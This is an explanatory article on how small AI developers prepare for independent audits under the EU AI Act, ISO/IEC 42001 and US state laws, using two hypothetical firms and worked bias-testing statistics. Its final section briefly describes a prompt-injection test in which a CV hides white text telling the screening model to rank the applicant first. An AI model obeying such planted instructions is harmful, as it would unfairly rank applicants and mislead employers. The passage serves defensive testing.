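# How smaller AI developers prepare for independent safety audits

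## What counts as a smaller developer and when an independent audit applies

In an independent safety audit, a body with no stake in the AI developer or the result examines the developer's systems or working practices against stated criteria. Accountants and medical-device assessors have done comparable work for decades, but the practice is new in AI, and most public debate about it concerns the few companies that train the largest models. Many more firms build AI on a modest scale, often on top of another company's model. Some of them now face audits too, because a law requires one or a customer won't sign a contract without one. In a company of 20 people, staff who already have other jobs do the preparation.

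### Audits, evaluations and certificates

An evaluation measures what an AI system does. For example, a tester might give a CV-screening program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often the scores differ. The tester can simply report that number, but an auditor must compare the evidence (test results, documents, interviews with staff) with a requirement and judge whether the firm meets it. Certification follows an audit against a published standard, when a certification body issues a certificate that the firm can show to its customers.

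Conformity assessment is the broadest of these terms. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) defines it, following a 2008 EU regulation, as showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or body meets specified requirements. The definition doesn't specify who must do this. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, it is often the developer alone, so a firm can complete a conformity assessment without any outside review.

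Auditors classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself, even if it hires a consultant to help. In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest in the outcome and is typically a customer who sends a long questionnaire before buying. Only a third-party check, in which the examiner has no interest on either side, is an independent audit, though the developer usually still pays for it. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, note that scholars have criticised the EU for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the firms they assess.

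### Size limits

A "smaller developer" is a firm below the size limit in the relevant AI audit rule. These limits differ, so a company can be small under one law and large under another.

EU law has two categories of smaller company. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to 50 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 43 million. A small mid-cap has outgrown the SME limits but has fewer than 750 staff and, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both definitions to the AI Act in July 2026, taking them from two European Commission recommendations. Linked companies count towards the limits, so a 20-person subsidiary of a large group is not an SME. Firms in either category get some lighter paperwork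 and lower maximum fines, but they are not exempt from any assessment the Act requires.

### Why the frontier laws pass over small firms

American lawmakers have set much higher thresholds. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that train the most advanced models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

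Frontier developers that qualify must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes 500 million dollars in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and have to comply from around 1 April. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

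In Illinois, a frontier developer below the revenue limit must still publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. No auditor checks its compliance. The Act does not specify whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model must also count the computing operations used in the original training run. The revenue limit would exempt a small company from audits either way.

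California and New York apply the same $500 million limit but require no audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A bill that died in Utah's senate this year would have put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, comes closer to covering small firms. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. The July version, outlined in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would require a yearly compliance audit for developers that have gross revenue above 50 million dollars and spent at least 1 billion dollars on AI development over the preceding 36 months. Under that text, a laboratory with 200 staff, revenue just over 50 million dollars and 1 billion dollars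 of investors' money spent on training runs could count as a large frontier developer while also counting as an SME in Europe. Trahan released a revised version in November, and the thresholds could change again before any vote.

Six of the largest AI companies have also promised to accept an outside auditor or evaluator, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. No small firm signed the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

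The case for these high limits is that computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, and revenue is a measure of whether a developer can pay an auditor. The revenue test is weaker, because a well-funded laboratory with few customers can train the same model as one with high revenue. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even that would leave out the typical small firm, which sells software that runs on a frontier model but has never trained one.

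### How an audit reaches a small firm

Whether a small firm needs an audit usually depends on how its product is used. The AI Act imposes its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, regardless of the developer's size. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive areas including employment, education, law enforcement and biometrics. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party check under EU product law, as some medical devices and toys do.

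Most Annex III systems do not require an independent assessment. For points 2 to 8, which cover everything except biometrics, the provider checks its own system and documents, a procedure the Act calls internal control. Point 1 covers biometric systems for remote identification, for sorting people into categories by their physical traits, and for recognising emotions. Providers of these systems may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal) or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out independent assessments, must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

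For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. In many cases this involves a notified body. The July regulation clarified that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use one. If the product law lets manufacturers assess themselves using harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided the standards or specifications they apply also cover the AI Act's requirements. Machinery is no longer covered by this part of the regime, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the separate machinery law. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that procedures designed for other products suit AI, arguing that the resulting risk classification takes too little account of dangers specific to AI.

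The rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU postponed most of these duties from August 2026, largely because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its provider significantly changes the design, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for software companies, since they revise their products constantly and changing the underlying model could well count as a significant change.

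Outside the EU rules, the most common pressure is commercial, as a large customer or an insurer may ask a small developer for a certificate before buying or providing cover. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An accredited certification body can audit a firm against it. AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance.

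Such a certificate would also have had legal value in Colorado, where the state's first AI statute offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001 and also found and fixed their own violations. Colorado repealed that statute before it took effect, and its replacement has no such defence. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advises companies to keep the programmes they built as a matter of sound governance.

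A customer can also pass on its own legal duty. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer is legally responsible, but the vendor often has to supply the data or arrange the audit. The claim in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that Illinois has the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement is therefore too broad, though it holds for laws aimed at developers of frontier models.

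A small developer can also volunteer for an audit. California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems and models, according to the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's sponsor. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The most likely reason for a small developer to take part is that no customer has yet named a standard and the firm wants outside evidence to show.

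### Two example firms

Two hypothetical firms each have 20 staff, 3 million euros in annual revenue and customers in the EU. Both are well within the limits for an SME and far below the US thresholds, so no frontier AI law would require them to have an independent audit.

Firm A sells CV-screening software that runs on another company's language model. Because it sells the software under its own name, Firm A is the "provider" under the AI Act. The provider's duties for the finished system fall on Firm A rather than on the model's developer. Screening job applicants is an employment use under Annex III, so Firm A does its own assessment and needs no notified body.

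Firm A needs an audit because one of its customers asks for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A certification body will examine how the firm manages its AI work, including who is responsible for what, how it assesses risks and whether its records support this. The certificate will not establish that the software ranks applicants fairly, which has to be evaluated separately. It also will not replace the EU conformity assessment, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the harmonised standards that give a legal presumption that a system meets the Act. Firm A therefore has to prepare for both on different deadlines, and the customer's may well fall before December 2027.

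Firm B sells remote biometric identification software, which recognises people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces with a database. The software falls under point 1 of Annex III. Unless Firm B can fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering the Act's requirements, it must pass an assessment by a notified body before it places a new system on the market after 2 December 2027. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, so this example assumes that Firm B sells to private operators of large sites.

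If Firm A fails its certification audit, it may lose one contract, but it can still sell to everyone else. Firm B cannot lawfully put its new system on the EU market unless it satisfies the notified body.

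## Self-assessment: finding out which rules apply and what is missing

Both firms start with a self-assessment, in which their own staff work out which rules cover each product and which requirements the firm does not yet meet. This stage costs the least, but a mistake here affects every later stage. If Firm A wrongly decides that its CV screener is not high-risk, it will skip nearly all the work that the AI Act requires, and nobody outside the firm may notice for years.

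### From a product list to a risk class

The staff first list every AI system that the firm sells or uses, recording its version, underlying model, model supplier, customers and input data. Suppose Firm A finds three: the CV screener, which scores applicants against a vacancy; a document reader, which turns CVs into database fields and which some customers buy on its own; and a support chatbot on the company's website.

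Next, the firm writes down each system's intended purpose, on which most of the classification depends. Under the AI Act, this is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission counts high-risk uses as part of the purpose if the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service won't help if the examples on the website show recruiters using the system. If Firm A wants its document reader to count as a plain conversion tool, its sales staff have to stop promising that it finds the best candidates.

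The firm can then classify each system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a web page for providers, has a checklist of six questions:

1. Is the product an AI system as the Act defines one?
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I?
4. Does Annex III list its use?
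5. If so, does the exception in Article 6(3) apply?
6. Was it on the market before the rules took effect?

The assessment ends at the fourth question for the chatbot, though Firm A must still tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The screener and the document reader go on to the fifth question because both concern recruitment. The answer to the fourth question depends only on a system's purpose, so both go on even though a human recruiter makes the final decision.

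### The Article 6(3) exception

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the provider intends it to do at least one of four things. The examples come from the European Commission's draft guidelines:

- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for.
- Improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it.
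- Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is the standard case.
- Prepare for an assessment, as when a system gives an official the relevant legal provisions without analysing the case.

A system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt, and the Commission does not ask for a separate judgement of whether the system is risky. But the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, in light of the general rule that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system that scores or ranks its input, or labels documents "useful" and "less useful", goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A system that recommends an outcome in a specific case goes beyond a preparatory task.

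A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Firm A's screener does this to every applicant, so it is high-risk. The rule can also cover products that look harmless. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. It could meet the third condition, but it cannot use the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

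The document reader has a good case for exemption when a customer buys it alone, since turning unstructured data into structured data is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. It would lose that case if it began to infer an applicant's seniority or suitability. The Commission assesses linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so the reader can be exempt when sold alone but part of a high-risk system when it feeds the screener.

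To use the exception for the document reader, Firm A must write down its reasoning before the product goes on the market. According to the Commission, this record should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. An authority can ask for the record at any time, and it can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

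Firm A must also register the exempt system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but lawmakers kept it in a reduced form. The July regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deleted two entries from the registration form: the summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is on sale. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects that campaigners will struggle to track systems across borders.

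These readings could still change, because the guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026 are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, gives the end of 2026 as the adoption date. A firm that classifies its products now should record which version it used, and can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a national authority about doubtful cases.

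### Mapping the requirements and scoring the gaps

Once the screener is classed as high-risk, Firm A lists what the Act requires for it. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for customers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Its customer wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification as well, so it makes sense to list both sets of requirements together so that one risk assessment can cover both. The EU part of the list is provisional because most of the harmonised standards that will spell out the requirements are still in development (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

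Firm A can now rule out some of the work. It did not train the model underneath its product, so the Act's data-quality rules apply only to its test data. If it later fine-tuned the model on old hiring decisions, the rules would cover those decisions too. As an SME, it may also use a simplified technical documentation form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept.

Staff then score each requirement as missing, partial or in place. The useful discipline is to score only what they can show. A developer who checks for bias before every release but writes nothing down has done some good work, yet an auditor would have nothing to examine, so the score is "partial" at best. Part of Firm A's analysis might look like this, with the repairs in order of priority:

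| Requirement | Current state | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and bias testing (AI Act) | Partial: one test, on an older model version | Undated spreadsheet | Build a documented test set and rerun it whenever the model changes |
| Agreement with the model supplier (AI Act) | Missing: standard online terms only | Copy of the terms | Ask for written commitments on known limitations, test access and notice of changes |
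| Event logs (AI Act) | Partial: deleted after 30 days | Recent log files | Keep logs for at least six months and record the model version |
| Risk assessment (AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001) | Partial: discussed once, at launch | Meeting notes | Write a risk register with a named owner and review dates |
| Human oversight (AI Act) | Partial: recruiters can override a score | Screenshot of the override button | Tell customers when to override, and record each case |
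| Internal audit (ISO/IEC 42001) | Missing | None | Schedule it once the other records exist |

Testing comes first because customers are already using the screener, and a biased ranking harms applicants now, whatever the date of the audit. It is also the step that could force changes to the product. Checking for ethnic bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law strictly protects. The July regulation lets Firm A process such data for this purpose only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and the firm must delete it after correcting the bias.

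The next two repairs take little work but a lot of waiting. Logs accumulate only from the day Firm A changes the setting. The supplier also has to reply, and a large model company may be slow to negotiate with a customer of 20 people. The Act gives Firm A some support by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, and the July regulation added fines for breaking this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish under an open licence.

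The risk register ranks above the oversight instructions because it also serves the ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which may come first. Another firm might reasonably order the list differently. It matters more that each repair has an owner and a date, since a gap analysis without them tends to go unused.

### Tools that guide the work

Small firms can use ready-made questionnaires, but these cover different parts of self-assessment and some are out of date. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Act Conformity Tool* assigns a system one of four risk levels, based on the user's answers about its functions, field of use and potential impact, and produces a report with advice. It does not examine the system itself. In September 2026 its web page still showed the Act's original timetable, so a firm planning from it would have worked to the wrong deadlines. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance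 Checker* is a similar tool, still in beta. The Czech Telecommunication Office notes that the checker's results are neither legal advice nor an official Commission position, and recommends consulting a lawyer before acting on them.

The UK's AI Management Essentials tool asked how an organisation manages its AI work and did not cover its products. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to return action points along with the answers, but DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) announced in February that DSIT would not publish the tool. Most of the 65 responses to its consultation were favourable, but every firm got the same questions, whatever its size and whether it built AI or bought it. Firms that rely on another company's model often could not see the training data they were asked about. DSIT now plans simpler guidance for SMEs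 that deploy AI, which will be less useful to developers like Firm A.

Two European tools start from ethical principles. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a set of questions that an EU expert group published in 2020 to help firms check their systems against seven requirements, such as transparency and human oversight. It is four years older than the AI Act, so it does not classify systems or follow the Act's articles, and it works best as a prompt for discussion. Germany's MISSION KI standard is more structured, and it builds on the same group's ethics guidelines, according to the OECD's *MISSION KI* entry. The firm describes its use case, analyses what harm a failure could do, and assesses the system against criteria in six quality dimensions. The result is a report on how far the system meets each one. The standard has been available, with an online test portal, since November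 2025, according to *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025) by VDE, the German electrical engineering association that helped to write the standard. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) advertises paid help with the process. MISSION KI covers only systems below the high-risk threshold, so Firm A could use it for the document reader but would get no credit under the Act for using it on the screener.

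Singapore's tools come closest to measuring the system itself. The older one, AI Verify, is open-source software that combines a checklist on the firm's processes with technical tests of conventional machine-learning models. In May 2025, Singapore released a Starter Kit for testing applications that run on language models. The kit is voluntary guidance on when, what and how to test, and companies can run the tests on a platform called Project Moonshot (Roy Choudhury, *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation*, 2025). The consultation version covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks, and attacks through hostile prompts. None of these directly covers unfair ranking of applicants, which is Firm A's main hazard, so the firm would have to design that test itself. Results may also depend on who runs the tests. Companies in the pilot behind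 the kit told the AI Verify Foundation that they wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system.

### How far to trust the answers

The first step, classifying a system by risk, can be hard. In 2023, while the AI Act was still a bill, appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 AI systems used in business. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not settle the remaining 40%. The final Act and the Commission's examples have probably cleared up some of those cases. The 40% figure measures how often specialists were unsure, not how often firms misclassify their systems. To measure firms' errors, an outside assessor would have to classify the same systems without seeing the firms' answers.

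The evidence on scoring is weaker still because it consists of opinions. Respondents to DSIT's consultation thought that technical terms and subjective questions would make it hard for firms without expertise to answer accurately. A few doubted the value of asking how often a firm reviews its AI policy, because regular reviews can still be poor.

Those complaints lead to the usual objection that checklists reward optimism. The people filling them in often built the product and want to sell it. Firm A's staff could truthfully say they test for bias because of one old spreadsheet, while a more careful firm with the same spreadsheet might say it doesn't and look worse. The temptation to answer optimistically is greatest with Article 6(3), where a favourable answer removes almost all the work.

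Defenders reply that a checklist costs little and that someone can check the answers later. That is a good reply for a firm seeking certification. An auditor will ask Firm A for the evidence behind each score within months, so inflating the scores would only delay the repairs. The reply is much less convincing for an exempt system, because no auditor is due to examine it. Market surveillance authorities can examine it if they have the staff and a reason to pick that product. The Commission also encourages customers to look up exemptions in the EU database, but the entry no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons, so a careful customer of the document reader would have to ask Firm A for the assessment itself.

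## Assembling the evidence an auditor will ask for

Once Firm A has scored its gaps, it has to fill them with records that an outsider can check. An auditor usually takes a sample and follows it through the records, and rarely reads a firm's whole file. The auditor might pick version 4.2 of the CV screener and ask which test report covers it, which data the test used and who approved the release. Or the auditor might start with a recruiter's complaint and trace it to the investigation, the repair and the version that produced the score.

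### What goes into the file

For that kind of tracing, a record needs a date, the system version it concerns, enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, and a pointer to the requirement it supports. The table applies these criteria to the records an auditor is most likely to sample. The last column gives the matching point in the EU AI Act's *Annex IV*, which sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation for a high-risk system.

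| Record | Usable version | Weak version | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description | Intended purpose, model version, prompts and score threshold for one numbered release | Sales slides | Points 1 and 2(a) to (c) |
| Data records | Source, dates, permissions and make-up of each test set, with a frozen copy | A folder of CVs that staff keep adding to | Points 2(d) and 2(g) |
| Risk file | Each hazard with an owner, a countermeasure and the test that checks it | A list from launch day | Points 3 and 5 |
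| Test plans and results | Pass limit written before the run, code, raw outputs, signed and dated report | One percentage in an email | Points 2(g), 3 and 4 |
| Event logs | Time, system version and model version for every score | Logs that vanish after 30 days | No direct entry; Article 12 requires them |
| Human-oversight instructions | Guidance for the current version, plus a count of overrides | Screenshot of the override button | Points 1(h), 2(e) and 3 |
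| Change history | What changed and why, which tests staff reran, who approved it | Notes such as "fixed scoring" | Points 2(f) and 6 |
| Incident records | Date, version, people affected, cause, repair | Scattered support emails | No direct entry; point 9 covers monitoring after release |

Event logs are important even though Annex IV does not list them, because an auditor can use them to confirm that customers were using the version Firm A tested. A good test report on version 4.2 is of little use if half the customers were still on 3.9.

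Some records are ambiguous even when they are complete. If recruiters overrode 3 scores out of 10,000, the screener may be very good, or the recruiters may be accepting whatever it produces. Firm A would need to review a sample of accepted scores with a recruiter to find out which. An empty incident register is also ambiguous. A short monthly note recording that someone read the support tickets and found nothing relevant is better evidence.

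A company of 20 people can save the most time by letting its ordinary work produce the records. The code repository already dates and versions every change, and a script can run the tests at each release and save the outputs. The company then needs only an index that links each requirement to the record that supports it. Writing the whole file in the month before the audit takes longer, and the dates will show the auditor that the records were written after the work was done.

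### Annex IV and the simplified form

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires some information that a software team would not normally write down. Firm A has to explain its main design choices and assumptions, including what the system optimises for and the trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. It must also justify why its performance metrics suit this particular system. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Article 11 requires Firm A to keep the documentation up to date, so each new release may require edits.

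Under point 7, the provider must list the harmonised standards it applied. Where it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission recently cited its first such standard, EN 18286, but that standard covers the provider's quality management system. Firm A therefore still has to describe its own solutions for matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, which takes more writing than citing a standard.

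The Commission's simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, should reduce documentation work for SMEs and small mid-caps. Firms that choose the simplified option must use this form rather than write their own short version.

The Act has promised a simplified documentation form since 2024, but there was no sign of it by early December 2026, and the July amendments set no deadline for it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary dated 20 November, describes the simplification but does not point to a form. The Commission is consulting from 16 November to 15 January 2027 on a related template, for customers who must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It also has until 2 September 2027 to adopt a template for monitoring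 plans.

A small firm that waits for the simplified form may run out of time. It would do better to collect the evidence now, in the order of Annex IV of the EU AI Act, and move it into the form later, since the form changes how a firm presents the required elements but removes none of them. ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), from a European standards body, is another possible starting point, but it is a technical report and using it creates no presumption that a system meets the Act.

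The form will also help with some audits more than others. Firm B, which sells biometric identification, would benefit directly if it needs a notified body. The notified body only has to accept the format, though, and under Annex VII of the Act it can still examine the test data and ask for further evidence or tests. Firm A's certification auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 is not a notified body and has no duty to accept the form.

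### One claim, from assertion to evidence

Firm A tells customers that its screener's selection rates do not differ unduly by sex. An auditor could not check this claim because the firm has not defined "selection rate" or "unduly."

Suppose the screener shortlists every applicant who scores above a fixed threshold. The selection rate for women is the share of female applicants who are shortlisted, and the metric is the men's rate minus the women's. The Act sets no maximum gap, so Firm A must choose and justify one. One possible reference is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate, but has no legal force in the EU. If the screener shortlists about 25% of men, four-fifths of that is 20%, so Firm A sets its limit at 5 percentage points in either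 direction. It records the limit before running the test, because a limit chosen afterwards is weak evidence.

The firm has 200 CVs from past applicants, half from women and half from men. The screener shortlists 25 men and 21 women, a gap of 4 points. That is inside the limit, and it would be tempting to stop there. But another 200 applicants would have given a somewhat different gap, and the standard error estimates how much it would vary:

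√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 100) = √0.003534 ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. Here the margin is 11.7 points, so the interval runs from −7.7 to 15.7 points. The data are compatible both with a screener that slightly favours women and with one that severely disadvantages them.

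Firm A can claim a pass only if the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, and it has found a failure if the whole interval lies beyond 5 points. Anything else is inconclusive. The same calculation gives these results for other outcomes:

| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 4 | −7.7 to 15.7 | Inconclusive |
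| 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0 | −12.0 to 12.0 | Inconclusive |
| 25 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 16 | 5.8 to 26.2 | Fail |
| 500 of 2,000 | 480 of 2,000 | 1 | −1.7 to 3.7 | Pass |
| 500 of 2,000 | 420 of 2,000 | 4 | 1.4 to 6.6 | Inconclusive |

With 100 CVs of each sex, the screener could not pass even if it treated men and women identically. It could fail only if it shortlisted 9 or fewer women for every 25 men. A test this small can detect a severe disparity, but it can't support Firm A's claim to its customers.

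In the last row, the interval excludes zero, so the screener very probably shortlists women less often, but there is too little data to tell whether the gap exceeds the limit. Firm A would need roughly 13,600 CVs of each sex to show that a measured gap of 4 points was within the limit, so it would be better to look for the cause now.

If the true gap is 1 point, Firm A needs about 1,800 CVs from each sex for an 80% chance of passing. Running 3,600 CVs through a language model costs little, but a small vendor may struggle to obtain them because its customers hold the applications and need a lawful basis for sharing them. Guessing applicants' sex from their first names would get some people wrong, which tends to make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Men and women may also have applied for different jobs, so Firm A should compare rates within each type of job, though these smaller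 groups will have wider intervals.

A paired test needs far fewer CVs. Firm A takes 200 CVs and runs each one twice, changing only the name and other direct signs of sex. Suppose 7 CVs make the shortlist only in the male version and 5 only in the female version. The gap is 2 out of 200, or 1 percentage point, with an interval of roughly −2.4 to 4.4, which is within the limit. The interval is narrower because comparing two versions of the same CV removes differences between applicants.

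However, this test supports a narrower claim. If the screener marks down career breaks, which are more common among women, the male and female versions of a CV with a break lose the same number of points. The paired test would then show no bias even as women's selection rate fell in real use. Firm A should run both tests, and if it can run only the paired one, it should change what it tells customers.

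The finished entry in the file might read: "Screener 4.2, test set 7, 2,000 applicants of each sex: gap 1 point, 95% interval −1.7 to 3.7, limit 5." The developer attaches the reasons for choosing the metric and the limit, the code, the raw outputs and a signature. If the result is inconclusive, the entry should record that and give the date of a larger test. An auditor is likely to trust the rest of the file more if it includes inconclusive results.

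Data on sex is an easy case because EU data protection law does not include it among its specially protected categories. Ethnicity is included, and Firm A must delete that data once it has corrected the bias, which makes the evidence harder to preserve. The amended Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also bars other parties from accessing the data. An auditor who arrives later cannot rerun the test on the original data, but Firm A can keep the code, the totals for each group, the signed report and the required record of why it needed the data. It is unclear how the ban on outside access fits with a notified body's right to examine test data.

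### What the model supplier has to provide

Firm A did not train the language model under its product, so it can't say what data went into the model or how the supplier filtered it. Annex IV makes some allowance for this. Its list applies only as far as it is relevant to the system, and it includes how the provider used, integrated or modified other companies' pre-trained tools. Firm A can document that part in full: the model's name and version, the prompts, the settings, and the code that turns an answer into a score. It depends on the supplier for everything about how the model was built.

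Under Article 25(4) of the amended Act, the written agreement between Firm A and its supplier must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that Firm A needs to comply fully, in line with the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act leaves the details to the two companies.

Article 25(2) is more specific, but it applies when one company takes another's finished AI system and becomes its new provider, for example by turning a general office assistant into a CV screener. The original provider must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Firm A builds on a model rather than a finished system, so paragraph 4 fits its case better. It can still use the list in paragraph 2 as a first draft of its agreement.

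Paragraphs 2 and 4 also have different exceptions. An original provider has no duties under paragraph 2 if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms may be enough, so a company that wants to avoid the work has a reason to add one. Paragraph 4 has no such exception, and its exemption for open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a firm that downloads an open model to have a written agreement with a publisher that may not know the firm exists. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle how this should work.

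Firm A also has less leverage today than these rules suggest. Article 25 will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, so until then a supplier can decline to negotiate without breaching it. After that date, breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. For SMEs the maximum is the lower of the two figures, according to Legal 500, which for Firm A would be 90,000 euros. Both companies are required to have an agreement, so Firm A could also risk a fine if it never asks the supplier for an agreement.

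The AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training content and give information to the firms that build on their models. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, presents this last duty to small businesses as a reason to start asking questions. Annex XII of the Act lists what those firms should receive, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Makers of open models don't have to supply this information unless the model poses systemic risk. Makers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

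Some suppliers have not done even the public part. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or joined its informal compliance talks. If Firm A's supplier is one of them, the firm should keep dated copies of its own request to the supplier and any reply. These records won't replace the missing information, but they can show an auditor that the supplier is responsible for the gap.

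### What Firm A must test for itself

Even complete documentation from the supplier would not show whether the CV screener works. The supplier may have measured bias in general conversation, or accuracy on public benchmarks, but it has never seen Firm A's prompts or threshold. A small change to either can alter who makes the shortlist, even if the model stays the same.

Firm A therefore has to test the assembled product. It should check how often the shortlist agrees with experienced recruiters, and whether that holds for men and women, for older applicants and in each language it sells in. Because a language model can give different answers to identical input, the firm should run the same CVs several times and record how many applicants move across the threshold between runs. It should also test CVs with hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to rank the applicant first.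 For these tests, the firm needs nothing from the supplier beyond ordinary access to the model.

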